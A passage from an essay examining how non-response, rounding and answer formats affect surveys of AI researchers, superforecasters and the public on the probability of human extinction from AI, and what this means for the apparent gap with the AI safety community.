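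Dropout could have skewed the 2022 survey more, because only 73% of respondents finished it. If the other 27% had all been the least worried, the true median would have been near the 32nd percentile of the finishers' answers, which could be well below 5%. But if sceptics had been dropping out in 2022, the median should have fallen in 2023, when nearly everyone finished, and it was 5% in both years on the plainest wording of the question. The 2023 survey went to authors from more venues, but those from the original venues gave similar answers to the rest.

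The remaining cause, refusal, accounts for nearly all the missing people. The invitation did not mention risk, so most of those who ignored it were probably not reacting to the questions about extinction, but the 492 who looked at the survey and left might have been. Grace notes that extinction first came up on the third page, and she thinks many had left by then. Among those who answered, 57.8% gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" long-run outcomes such as human extinction. Even if all 492 left in disapproval and would have put the risk below 5%, including them would lower that share only to about 49%, which would put the median just under 5%.

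Some people who never opened the survey may have recognised the organisers or remembered press coverage of earlier rounds. In 2022 Grace sent invitations with various logos, including the logo of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is known for warning about AI. Each combination of logos had a response rate of 8–9% before the later reminders. She also varied other parts of the invitation and does not present this as a careful experiment, but a strong reaction to the institute's name would probably have shown up in these rates.

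Grace accepts that AI safety researchers are probably keener than others to take part. A handful even wrote to check that their colleagues had received an invitation. To see whether such people produced the 5% median, she looked only at respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Their median was also 5%. For those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal", it was 9%. (One table in the paper has 71% of this second group giving extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, while another gives the group a median of 5% for the same outcomes. Both can't be right.)

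This is good evidence that worried enthusiasts did not create the headline figure. It is much weaker evidence about missing sceptics, because excluding over-represented respondents doesn't add the views of people who didn't take part. Some of those people may have thought about the subject a lot and concluded that it was a distraction. Others may have thought about it as little as Grace's subgroup but dismissed it more firmly. The $50 payment helps with this problem, since it gave people with no interest in the subject a reason to spend 15 minutes on the survey.

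### How much selection would it take?

Small differences in willingness to respond can move a median across a threshold. Imagine 10,000 researchers, of whom 4,000 would put the risk at 5% or more and 6,000 would put it lower. If 18% of the more worried group respond and 12% of the less worried, the surveyors receive 720 answers from each. Their sample splits evenly at 5%, although only 40% of the population would say 5% or more. The overall response rate is 14.4%, about the same as ESPAI's, and the surveyors could not detect the problem from the 1,440 completed forms alone.

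The correction is simple if the two response rates are known:

true odds = odds in the sample × (response rate of the less worried ÷ response rate of the more worried)

The odds are the number of people whose estimate is at least 5% divided by the number whose estimate is lower. In the example, they are 1 in the sample and 12/18 in the population. For ESPAI's question on extremely bad outcomes, the odds in the sample were 57.8 to 42.2, or 1.37. The population would split evenly if the more worried researchers were 1.37 times as likely to respond as the others. With an overall response rate of 15%, about 17.3% of the more worried researchers and 12.7% of the others would have responded.

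Grace and colleagues used public information to compare random samples of 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. Invitees with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average invitee, which supports Mitchell's guess that such surveys attract more junior people.

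These imbalances seem to have had little effect on the estimates of extinction risk. Researchers in industry and academia had the same median of 5%. Of respondents with at least 1,000 citations, 59% gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of 5% or more, almost the same as in the whole sample, although the figure was lower, at 48%, among people who had spent twenty years or more in their field. People who took their first degrees in Asia were 84% as likely to respond as the average, and their median for extinction was 10%, so their underrepresentation may have slightly lowered the overall estimates.

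Being busy or well paid could easily stop someone from answering a survey, but it is less clear how an opinion about extinction would do so when the invitation didn't mention extinction. A ratio of 1.37 therefore looks rather high for an effect of opinion alone, though not high enough to rule out.

The 85% who did not take part are a majority, so without some assumption about their answers, the median for the whole population could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The share of researchers who would give extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance could be anywhere from 9% to 94%. If respondents split the same way, about 87% of those invited would have to answer before the data alone could prove that half the population was at or above 5%.

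Surveys of this kind have low response rates. Grace cites an analysis by Hamilton that found a median response rate of 26% across 199 surveys, with about 10% expected for invitation lists as long as hers. A more recent survey of AI researchers by O'Donovan and colleagues had a response rate of 4%. A low response rate makes bias possible but doesn't show that there is any.

There is very little direct evidence on why people refuse. In 2024 Grace's team gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Twelve of the tens of thousands did, and two of them gave reasons connected with their opinions, such as not wanting to help campaigns to slow AI down or to draw attention away from present-day problems. Suppose that everyone with such reasons would answer below 5% and that the other non-respondents resemble the respondents. The first group would then have to make up about 16%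 of non-respondents for the population to split evenly between answers below 5% and answers of 5% or more. Two out of twelve is 17%, but with so few replies the real share could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 48%.

Grace suggests a better test, which is to pay some people much more than $50. If the extra money brought in more respondents and their median was lower, sceptics had probably been staying away. Comparing existing surveys is a weaker test. In a 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues, which Grace and colleagues mention, 524 of 2,652 invited researchers (20%) took part. The median for extremely bad outcomes was 2%, against 5% in every ESPAI round from 2016 to 2023. A higher response rate with a lower median is what we would expect if sceptics were less likely to respond. But the 2016 ESPAI also had a somewhat higher response rate than the 2023 round, and its median was the same.

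### Who joined the forecasting tournament, and who left

Recruiting for the XPT was harder than for ESPAI, because the XPT organisers asked for four months of work, while ESPAI took about 16 minutes. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, describes the recruiting in *#200*, a podcast interview (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). To find experts, the organisers approached people in academic labs, industry and think tanks, and asked their professional networks to pass the invitation on. About 500 people applied. Karger calls the result "in many ways a convenience sample" and does not claim that it represents experts in general.

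About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruist meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters, according to the full report as quoted by a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement.

Another reader pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out of the tournament, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. This reader suspected that selection began even earlier, when people signed up. Superforecasters routinely enter tournaments, but an expert who agrees to spend months debating extinction with strangers is probably unusually open to strange ideas, and so perhaps readier to accept arguments for extinction. Nobody had tested this, and the reader proposed doing so by giving participants a personality questionnaire. If the guess is right, the experts' median of 3% for extinction from AI is higher than a more ordinary group of experts would have given.

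It is unclear whether dropping out had much to do with people's opinions. One participant said they had engaged less than planned because of the effort, having spent about 90 minutes on a single initial forecast about pandemics. Another kept going partly because they had promised to take part and partly for the money. Karger considers the uneven dropout a serious problem for measuring whether debate changed people's minds, since many of those who might have changed their minds left. He worries less about the overall estimates because participants gave independent forecasts, though this doesn't address the absence of people who never applied.

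The same problem could affect the superforecasters. Someone who considers all these risks negligible has little reason to spend four months forecasting them. If a third of superforecasters stayed away for that reason, and all of them would have answered near zero, the true median would be the 25th percentile of the participants' forecasts, and the usual figure of 0.38% would be too high. Since selection may have raised both groups' medians, the reported ratio between them, 7.9, could be too large or too small.

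### Which way the missing answers push the gap

When sceptical outsiders don't answer, surveys understate the gap between outsiders and the community. In 2023 the community's 25% was 5 times the measured median of 5% for AI researchers, but if the true median was 2%, it was 12.5 times as high. So if non-response inflated the ESPAI figures, as some critics say, the community is further from ordinary researchers than the surveys suggest. If alarmed outsiders are the ones missing, the real gap is smaller than the measured one.

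Community surveys have the same weakness, but it has the opposite effect on the gap. Rationalists and effective altruists who think the risk from AI is small had little reason to attend the summit that produced the 25% figure, and some may have left the movements. If they are missing, the community's median is too high and the gap is exaggerated. ESPAI could compare respondents with non-respondents because conference proceedings list everyone who was eligible, but nobody has a similar list of rationalists and effective altruists.

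Even if unworried people are missing from both groups in equal proportion, their absence can still change the ratio between the groups' medians. Suppose surveys miss a third of each group, and everyone missed would have answered within the lowest quarter of recorded answers. Half of the whole group would then fall in that range, so the true median would be the reported 25th percentile. That is 14% for the summit attendees but 1% for the researchers in the 2024 ESPAI, because the researchers' answers are much more spread out. The ratio between the medians would rise from 2.5 to 14.

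Non-response could explain the gap only if unworried people were missing from the community's surveys in far greater proportion than from the researchers'. Even if the researchers' 10% were exactly right, the community's surveys would have to be missing more than a third of the community, all of them people with low estimates, for its true median to be 10%.

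## Do outsiders round small risks to zero?

People who answer a survey may not write down the number they have in mind. Someone who thinks AI has a 0.3% chance of wiping out humanity might type 0, because decimals look fussy or because 0.3% feels like no chance. If outsiders do this more often than rationalists and effective altruists, the gap between the groups' estimates will look wider than it is.

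### How people round percentages

Some of the best evidence on rounding comes from the Health and Retirement Study, which interviews Americans over 50 every two years and asks them for the percent chance of various events. Manski and Molinari's *Rounding Probabilistic Expectations in Surveys* (2010) found strong evidence of rounding in these answers. Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari's *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations* (2018) then tracked rounding across seven waves of interviews, from 2002 to 2014.

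The question most like one about AI catastrophe concerned the chance of a U.S. economic depression within ten years. Interviewers asked it about 50,000 times. The answer was exactly 50 in 23% of cases and 0 or 100 in another 15%. Only about 1% of the answers were not multiples of 5.

People take more care with small probabilities. About half of respondents gave finer answers near the ends of the scale than in the middle, and only about 5% did the reverse. But even near the ends, most answers were multiples of 5 or 10. Rounding also seems to be a stable personal habit, since about 80% of people stayed in the same or a neighbouring rounding category from one survey wave to the next. People with more education and higher cognitive scores rounded less.

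A zero can therefore mean different things. If someone rounds to whole percentages, it covers any credence up to 0.5%, but if they round to the nearest 10, it covers anything up to 5%. Giustinelli and colleagues deal with this by looking at how each person answers dozens of other questions and replacing each answer with a range. This method can't be used with a survey that has only one or two questions about AI.

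At least some people who answer 0 mean a small positive number. Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Maurer (2011), in *Assessing small nonzero perceptions of chance*, asked people how likely they were to catch swine flu, and to die of it if they did. Anyone who answered from 0 to 1% got a second question with more options in that range. Fewer people then said 0, and the revised answers better predicted their attitudes and what they reported doing about the disease.

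### When 50% means "I don't know"

People also use 50% in a way that has little to do with probability. In *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) found a spike of answers at 50 in surveys about fairly unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. The spike disappeared when respondents saw a scale with explicit options. The researchers concluded that some people facing an empty box write 50 because they are thinking of the phrase "fifty-fifty", which they use to mean that they have no idea.

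Later work supports this reading. *Measuring risk perceptions* (Bruine de Bruin and Carman, 2011) had people explain their answers, and those who said 50% were more likely than others to say that they had no idea or that nobody could know. These people don't seem to privately believe the chance is near 50%. *What Number is "Fifty‐Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002) compared answers written in empty boxes with answers on a numbered scale, and suggested that people who write 50 for this reason would probably give answers spread across the whole range if they saw the scale.

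Vague information seems to lead more people to answer 50%. Mandel and Irwin (2021), in *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, showed about 1,200 people a fictional intelligence forecast and asked what probability the analyst had in mind. The spike at 50% was larger when the forecast used "likely" or "unlikely" than when it gave a range of percentages.

Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018) report the largest experiment on this, a Dutch one, in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*. They asked 5,366 people 18 questions, mostly about health, and randomly assigned each person to type a number in an empty box, click on a line running from 0 to 100%, or click on a similar line with a magnifier that allowed a finer choice.

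In the empty box, 31% of answers were exactly 0, 50 or 100, compared with 5% on either line. These figures exaggerate the difference, because the computer recorded clicks on the lines to two decimal places and hardly anyone lands on exactly 50.00. With every answer rounded to a whole number, the shares were 32% for the box, 15% for the plain line and 20% for the line with the magnifier. Compared with the box, the plain line reduced the share of zeros by 9 percentage points and of fifties by 4. The average answers did not differ systematically between the formats, so the rounding in the box did not push them consistently up or down.

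People who scored below the median on a numeracy test and had to type into the box rounded the most. On the lines, less numerate people used the three favourite numbers about as often as everyone else. Across all three formats, 50 made up 11% of the less numerate group's answers and 7% of the more numerate group's, while 0 made up 9% in both groups (all rounded to whole numbers). If outsiders differ from rationalists mainly in being less comfortable with numbers, we should expect them to overuse 50 more than 0.

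### Zeros among superforecasters and AI researchers

The superforecasters in the XPT gave the lowest estimates of any group, so they seem the most likely to have rounded to zero, but few did. Of the 163 participants who forecast extinction from AI by 2100, only seven said exactly 0, including six of the 88 superforecasters. Zeros weren't limited to AI. Ten people gave 0 for extinction from nuclear war, and five, all superforecasters, gave 0 for extinction from any cause.

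Most participants who thought the risk was tiny typed a tiny number. Excluding zeros, the AI forecasts ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. Among superforecasters, the highest forecast was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero. People who write numbers as small as one in a million are clearly not rounding to whole percentages. The six who wrote 0 probably meant that the risk was too small to be worth a figure, since a literal zero would mean that no evidence could change their minds. The superforecasters' median is the same whatever they meant, as long as it was below 0.38%.

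AI researchers wrote zero much more often. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that a quarter of respondents in the 2022 round of ESPAI put the probability of an "extremely bad" long-run outcome at 0%. The format may have encouraged this. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", according to AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023). For a researcher who gave the worst outcome one chance in ten thousand, writing 0 was much easier than entering 0.01 and making the other four add up to 99.99.

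But the zeros did not change the headline median of 5%. It would have been the same if everyone who wrote 0 had written 0.01%, 1% or 4% instead. Rounding to zero could have lowered the median only if many of those people believed the risk was above 5%, and people who believe that have no reason to round it to zero.

Rounding to multiples of 5 probably matters more for this group. If everyone rounded to the nearest 5, the researchers' reported median of 5% could stand for a true median anywhere from 2.5% to 7.5%, and the summit attendees' 25% for one from 22.5% to 27.5%. The reported medians differ by a factor of 5, but the true factor could be anywhere from 3 to 11, so rounding could have made the gap look either larger or smaller than it is.

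### The American public's 1% and 15%

In June 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with close ties to effective altruism, asked 2,407 American adults for the percentage likelihood that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. After adjusting the sample to match the population, its researchers estimated that the most common answer was about 1%, the median 15% and the mean 26%. They also estimated that about 13% of people would answer exactly 0.

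The most common answer in a survey can be 1% even when the median is 15%, because the most common answer only has to be given more often than any other single answer. For example, out of 100 people, 13 might say 0%, 16 might say 1%, and 20 might give various figures from 2% to 14%. The other 51 might give answers from 15% to 100%, with a few at exactly 15% and no more than ten at any one number. The most common answer would then be 1%, although 71 people gave a higher one, and the median would be 15%.

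Half of the answers were 15% or lower, so the rest must average at least 37% to bring the overall mean up to 26%. In the imaginary hundred, the top 51 people would have to average about 48%. Some of them may sincerely expect disaster, but such high answers would also appear if many people wrote 50 because they had no idea. If ten of the hundred did so, removing them would lower the mean from 26% to about 23% and the median to below 15%.

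The same organisation's previous survey used words instead of percentages, and 66% of Americans called extinction from AI in the next ten years "not at all likely". For the next fifty years, the share was 46%. That is still hard to reconcile with a median of 15%, unless people who say "not at all likely" also enter 5 or 10 when asked for a number.

There is some evidence that outsiders round small risks to zero. In *'Immunity Passports' for SARS-CoV-2*, a study from the COVID-19 pandemic, people who chose "no risk" to describe their chance of future infection gave a median of 12.5% on a slider from 0 to 100%. Only 5% of all respondents put the slider at 0, and the most common answer was 50, chosen by 10%. At least in that study, people rounded to zero much more readily in words than in numbers.

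### What rounding does to an average

How much the zeros matter depends on which average the surveyors report. Suppose nine people have credences of 0.01%, 0.1%, 0.3%, 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. Besides the median and the mean, the surveyors could report the geometric mean, which is the ninth root of the nine numbers multiplied together. Forecasters like this average for estimates that differ by orders of magnitude because it keeps the largest one from dominating, but if even one person answers zero, the geometric mean is zero.

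| What the nine people write | Median | Mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their exact credences | 1% | 5.4% | 0.9% |
| The nearest whole percentage | 1% | 5.4% | 0% |
| The nearest multiple of 5 | 0% | 5.0% | 0% |
| Exact credences, but never less than 1% | 1% | 5.8% | 2.4% |
| Exact credences, but the people at 0.1% and 0.5% write 50 for "don't know" | 5% | 16.5% | 3.0% |

Rounding to whole percentages turns the three smallest credences into 0 and raises 0.5% to 1%. The median doesn't change, because the middle answer is still 1%. The mean barely moves, because the three credences rounded to 0 added up to less than half a percentage point. But the geometric mean falls to 0, as it does whenever any credence is 0.

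Analysts usually avoid that collapse by leaving out the zeros or replacing them with a tiny number. Without the seven zeros, the geometric mean of the XPT forecasts for AI extinction is about 0.4%. Counting each zero as one in a million lowers it to about 0.3%, and counting each as one in a quadrillion lowers it to about 0.1%. Nobody knows which number those seven people would have chosen, yet including them can cut the average of 163 forecasts to roughly a third or a quarter of what it would be without them.

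Most of the gap figures use medians. In the table, the median falls to zero only when people round to the nearest 5, because six of the nine answers are below 2.5%. If the XPT superforecasters had stuck to whole numbers, their median of 0.38% would also have become 0, and the ratio of the community's estimate to theirs would have gone from 66 to infinity. The gap in percentage points would have widened only from 24.6 to 25.

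Members of the community could round the same way without much effect on their own figures, because rounding a number near 25% to the nearest 5 changes it by about a tenth at most. Rounding to zero can therefore widen the ratio between the two groups' estimates even if both groups round equally often. But it doesn't seem to have produced the gap that surveys report, because the superforecasters mostly entered decimals, and the medians for AI researchers and the American public are well above zero.

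Rounding up is a bigger worry for anyone who thinks outsiders are already alarmed. Some people who believe the risk is 0.01% will answer 1% because 0 would mean impossible and 1 seems the smallest respectable number. If every superforecaster below 1% had done this, the superforecasters' median would have been 1% and the ratio would have shrunk from 66 to 25. Many of the Americans who answered 1% may have done this, given how far the public's estimates fell when the Forecasting Research Institute let people answer in the 1-in-X format.

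An answer of 50% from someone with no idea distorts the results more, because it is twice the community's median. Two such answers out of nine multiply the median in the table by five and triple the mean. Superforecasters have years of practice with probabilities and little reason to answer this way, so the effect should be largest among the general public, whose measured estimates are closest to the community's.

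## When outsiders say 5%, do they mean 5%?

Rounding rarely moves an answer by more than a few percentage points. A more serious worry is that someone who writes 5% may not mean anything close to 5%, and would have written one in a million if the question had looked different. The evidence for this comes mostly from one survey of the public, which the Forecasting Research Institute added to the XPT.

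### One sample, two sets of answers

The institute recruited 912 college graduates through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take online surveys, and asked them for percentages on the same risks the tournament covered. Their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction from AI. Both figures fell between those of the superforecasters and the experts. Ezra Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that he first wondered whether the institute had learned anything from the tournament that it couldn't have learned from random people on the internet.

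The institute then went back to the same people and showed them ten events with known probabilities. The list included a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). After reading it, people gave their estimates by filling in the X in "a 1-in-X chance".

| Outcome by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median in the 1-in-X format | First median ÷ second |
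|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction from AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

People probably don't live by either set of answers. The first implies that extinction from AI is 6,000 times as likely as one's own death by lightning, and the second that it is a hundred times less likely than death by lightning. The second set isn't obviously more accurate. If the chance of extinction by 2100 is 1 in 15 million and the rate stays constant, humanity can expect to last more than a billion years, longer than animals have existed.

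The absolute numbers were far lower in the second survey, but people kept roughly the same view of AI's share of the total extinction risk. Going by the medians, that share was 40% in the first survey and 50% in the second.

A median can also fall this far without everyone changing their answer. Suppose that everyone who first said less than 5%, and a few who said exactly 5%, dropped below one in 15 million, while everyone who said 10% or 30% kept their answers. The median would still drop below one in 15 million. The survey therefore doesn't show that people with high estimates abandoned them, which matters when applying the result to AI researchers.

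### The blank and the examples

The second survey differed from the first in both its answer format and its examples, and people were also answering for the second time. The institute would have needed four randomly assigned groups to separate the effect of the format from that of the examples: percentages with and without the examples, and the 1-in-X blank with and without them. Readers of the XPT announcement suggested similar experiments. One wanted to compare examples written as percentages, with 0.0003% for lightning, with a 1-in-X list whose rarest event was a fatal car accident, at 1 in 100. Another expected the blank to matter even with very few examples, because people mostly see odds for lotteries and percentages for elections.

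The institute has tried a version of the survey without the rarest examples. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that several people chose the lowest number still on the list. Their answers evidently depended on the list at least as much as on their beliefs about AI. Karger thought they might be very badly calibrated, or they might be using the bottom of the list to say that the risk is very low.

Older experiments suggest that the blank itself affects people's answers. In *Judged Lethality*, Fischhoff and MacGregor (1983) had people estimate how deadly twenty illnesses and other misfortunes are, using four equivalent formats with about 40 people in each. One group estimated how many people die out of every 100,000 affected. Another estimated how many survive for each one who dies, which is nearly the same task as filling in X. When converted to deaths per 100,000, the second group's average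 estimate was lower for all twenty causes, typically by a factor of about 11. For heart attacks, the first group's average was 13,011 and the second group's was 131.

The survivors-per-death format was also the least accurate of the four. Individual estimates were typically off by a factor of 33, compared with 10 to 13 in the other formats. Errors were largest for the deadliest conditions. People's answers for cancer implied about one death in 625 cases, when the true figure at the time was about three in eight. If the 1-in-X blank works the same way, it could make a risk of several percent look negligible.

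In *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood*, Persoskie and Downs (2015) asked people how likely various hazards were, using formats such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000", and showed some of them the likelihoods of other risks for comparison. The format strongly affected the answers, and the comparisons did not reduce that effect. They did tend to reduce gross overestimates of rare events, and changed estimates of likelier events less. So the fill-in-the-blank format and the examples probably both lowered the answers in the institute's survey.

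One reason may be that odds sound worse than percentages. *Understanding the 1-in-X format effect in risk communication* (Savadori and Pighin, 2025) describes a tendency to perceive a probability as higher when it is written as 1-in-X. A person who wants to say that something is unlikely can be satisfied with writing 2%. But "1 in 50" sounds more alarming, so in that format the same person may choose a much larger X, which means a lower probability.

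Even so, none of this comes close to explaining a factor of 600,000. The largest difference between two formats in the 1983 study was a factor of about 220. The hazards in that study kill people every year, though, and most respondents would have known someone with high blood pressure or cancer. Nobody has that sort of experience with human extinction, so the format could shift answers about it more.

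### Three readings of the survey

The simplest reading is that percentages inflate small risks. In the 1970s, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues found in *Judged frequency of lethal events* that people overestimate rare causes of death and underestimate common ones. Among the people in the 1983 study who estimated numbers of deaths, estimates fell only about sixfold for each tenfold drop in the real death rate. If the same pattern held down to a risk of one in 30 million, it would inflate an answer roughly tenfold.

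Random error can also inflate small numbers, because an answer near zero has far more room to be too high than too low. *Coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events* describes a model in which such error is enough to produce overestimates. But it would mostly affect the mean. If people are as likely to err downward as upward, half of their answers will still be at or below what they believe, so the median will barely change. It would take a systematic upward bias to produce a median of 2% among people who believe the chance is one in 30 million.

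Being asked about the risk might be part of what pushes people's estimates up. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's account, given by Morris (2023) in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, people usually treat very small probabilities as zero but give them too much weight once they are asked to think about the event. If so, the effect should be strongest among people who had never considered extinction from AI before being surveyed.

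A second interpretation is that the examples pushed the answers down. People who have just read about the chance of a newborn becoming president may assume the surveyor expects answers in millionths, and answer accordingly. This fits well with the fact that some people chose the lowest number on the list. On this view, the percentages were closer to what people believed than the answers to the second survey were.

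On the third reading, which I find the most convincing for the general public, many people started with a feeling, such as "very unlikely", rather than a number that could be distorted. They then looked for the place on the scale that matched it.

Slovic and Monahan (1994), in *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*, found that people's probability estimates depended on the answer options they were given. They gave 191 young adults, mostly students, 32 descriptions of psychiatric patients and asked for the probability that each patient would harm someone within three years. Half of the participants used a scale from 0 to 100% in steps of 10. The other half used a scale with extra options at the bottom, including 1%, 1 in 1,000 and less than 1 in 1,000, and a top option of "greater than 40%". The average answer was 44% on the first scale and 12% on the second.

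The participants' other judgments changed much less. The two groups ranked the patients almost identically, with a correlation of 0.95 between their average answers. The share of cases in which participants called a patient dangerous fell only from 37% to 30.5%. Most participants started using that word above a certain probability, typically 60% on the first scale and 20% on the second, both of which were about 60% of the way up the list of options. They seem to have known how worried they were about each patient and chosen a number by its position on the scale.

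AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes similar evidence from a small 2024 survey, in which about 570 Americans estimated how likely very advanced AI, if humanity develops it, is to cause extinction or substantial disempowerment. The median answer was 11% and the mean was 24%. Some people typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with buttons gave substantially lower answers. Nathan Young, who helped to run the survey, suspects that the buttons for "under 1%" and "1–5%" made low answers easier to notice and more respectable.

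The organisers call this poll "small and scrappy", and some answers were clearly unstable. After giving a number, people read an argument about AI risk and answered again. In the main round, 65% repeated their first answer, 20% went up and 15% went down. People using the slider moved much more in both directions, perhaps only because it is hard to hit the same spot twice. One person rated an argument four out of five for how compelling it was, then went from 26% to 0%. A reader of the write-up doubted that the typical American really believes there is a one-in-nine chance of extinction, because the world would look quite different if they did.

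Even a prominent official's estimate can be hard to interpret. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a podcast interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she had to be an optimist about AI and extinction. When the interviewer asked whether that meant zero, Khan said no, maybe 15%. Karger takes this as a sign that very smart people can be miscalibrated about low probabilities. Khan may also have considered 15% optimistic because she had heard many higher figures.

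If many people have no number in mind, there may be no question format that would reveal one. Their answers still count toward the median, and those answers depend largely on the scale.

### The AI researchers' 5%

Critics have used the public survey to challenge ESPAI's 2023 median of 5%. They argue that if college graduates can answer 5% and then 1 in 15 million, AI researchers might too. Grace and colleagues mention the survey among their paper's caveats, as another sign that forecasts depend on framing. In 2025 Grace gave four arguments against the stronger claim that researchers who write 5% mean something thousands of times smaller.

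Her first argument is that someone who believes the risk is 0.0001%, and who feels obliged to enter a whole number, would naturally type 0 or 1 rather than 5. This is a good reply if people start with a number and round it, but the study of psychiatric patients suggests that they often don't. On the scale with small options, 68% of answers were 10% or lower. If the other group had started from similar beliefs and rounded to the nearest ten, about two-thirds of its answers would have been 0 or 10, but only 11% were. People can evidently end up well above the nearest available number, though the effect may be weaker in the AI survey, where the researchers typed into a box instead of choosing from a list.

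Second, Grace argues that any interpretation of 5% has to fit the other answers. If 5% means less than 1%, does 10% mean less than 2%? What does 50% mean? Many researchers gave answers like 10% or 50%, and she finds it strange to suppose that the true distribution has many people above 10% and hardly anyone around 5%.

But the critics only need to reinterpret the low answers. In 2023, 53% of researchers answered below 10% on the most plainly worded question. If all of them meant a tiny probability, the true median would be tiny, even if everyone who wrote 10% or 50% meant exactly that. Such a split wouldn't be especially strange, since some researchers may regard the whole scenario as science fiction while others take it seriously.

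The objection affects the mean much less than the median. Counting every answer below 10% as zero would lower the 2023 mean of 16.2% by less than 5.3 percentage points, to about 11%. The objection is also harder to apply to the later round, where the median was 10%. At least half of the researchers in that round answered 10% or more, so critics would have to discount some of those answers too. At most, the objection would show that the typical researcher is much less worried than the median suggests, not that few researchers are worried.

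Third, Grace points out that the enormous drop has appeared only once, as far as she knows, and that the new answers might be no more reliable than the old ones. She is right about the drop's size, but earlier experiments on other hazards make its direction less surprising than she suggests. The results for cancer and heart attacks support her doubts about reliability, because the format that produced the lowest numbers in those cases was also the least accurate.

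Her last argument is that if a few examples of rare events could permanently lower people's estimates, those who had thought more about AI should give lower numbers, because they would have come across such examples. Instead, they give similar or somewhat higher ones. This argument would be stronger if researchers became interested in the subject at random. People who find the risk negligible have little reason to keep thinking about it, so their absence from the group that has thought most about AI could hide any lowering effect of further thought. People may also read about AI for years without practising how to tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-a-million chance.

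Together, these arguments make it hard to believe that most researchers who wrote 5% meant one in a million. But I don't think they rule out that researchers who had hardly considered the question before gave answers several times, or perhaps ten times, higher than what they believed.

### Would experts and superforecasters move too?

Nobody seems to know. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that, as of September 2024, the institute had not tried the examples and the 1-in-X blank on either group. One of its employees guessed that tournament participants' estimates would change less than the public's, but even if the factor by which they fell were a thousand times smaller, it would still be 600.

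Knowing a subject well doesn't seem to stop the answer scale from affecting people's probability estimates. Slovic and Monahan repeated their experiment with forensic clinicians, who assess dangerous patients for a living, and the answers again depended on the scale. Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), in *Violence Risk Assessment and Risk Communication*, found the same with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists who read summaries of real cases. AI researchers are in a similar position because they know the systems well but have no particular training in small probabilities. They are probably more at ease with numbers than most clinicians, which may help a little.

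Superforecasters are trained to give probabilities. Their small percentages were informative in the Good Judgment Project, and in the XPT many of them wrote numbers far below 1% with no list of rare events to prompt them. Their estimates also held fairly steady over four months of argument, with their median for extinction from AI going from 0.5% to 0.38%. The AI experts' median went from 6% to 3%. This is some evidence that both groups had actual views to report. It doesn't show whether the percentage format affected their answers, because everyone answered in percentages throughout and could look back at their first number.

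The institute has a project on how to elicit very low probabilities. In 2023, Morris set out a plan to check whether top forecasters contradict themselves when judging extremely rare events, and how accurate they are in simulated worlds where the researchers know the right answer. The institute was also testing new methods, such as asking whether a risk is higher or lower than the risk of a lightning strike. A reader urged the institute to find out which way the errors usually go, and expected people to write 0.001% when they mean 0.000001% far more often than the reverse.

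Researchers can ask people in several ways about a risk whose frequency is known, such as death from lightning or a falling fridge, and see which way produces the most accurate answers. By September 2024, a large experiment under Pavel Atanasov, one of the institute's collaborators, had collected a few hundred people's forecasts. Some ways of asking produced more accurate answers about low-probability events than others, but Karger warned that this might not hold up with more data.

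This project seems to have published no results. The Forecasting Research Institute posted in 2025 about the tournament's short-range accuracy, biosecurity and the forecasting skill of language models, but apparently not about this. Late that year, one of the people behind its LEAP panel said that the panel's surveys include tests of framing and promised to share more. Even if the results are good, a format that works for lightning and fridges might not work for an event that has never happened.

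### What this does to the gap

If answering in percentages inflates outsiders' estimates more than the community's, the true ratio between the groups is larger than the measured one. The 25% from the summit of AI safety leaders is 12.5 times the college graduates' 2% for extinction from AI, though the leaders were also counting disempowerment. If the graduates really meant 1 in 30 million and the leaders really meant 25%, the ratio is 7.5 million. If the examples pulled the graduates' answers down and 2% was about what they meant, the ratio stays at 12.5.

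Suppose, though, that the AI researchers' 5% in 2023 should have been 0.5%, making it 10 times too high. For the community to agree with them, its 25% would also have to come down to 0.5%, making it 50 times too high. That seems unlikely, because community members talk about probabilities constantly and the researchers mostly don't, but it depends on how much community members' own answers change with how the question is asked.

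Correcting for how people use numbers would probably shift the general public's estimates the most and superforecasters' the least, which could change which groups appear to agree. Some Americans are surely alarmed about AI, but a typical American who answers 15% may be further from the rationalist and effective altruist community's view than a superforecaster who answers 0.38% and means that number literally.

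## How much depends on the outcome and the time horizon that a question names?

People who mean exactly what they write can still seem to disagree because they answered different questions. A question about AI catastrophe has to name an outcome, such as extinction or loss of control, and it usually sets a deadline. It may also name a cause or ask people to assume something. The surveys behind the reported gap differ on all of these.

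### Four questions for the same researchers

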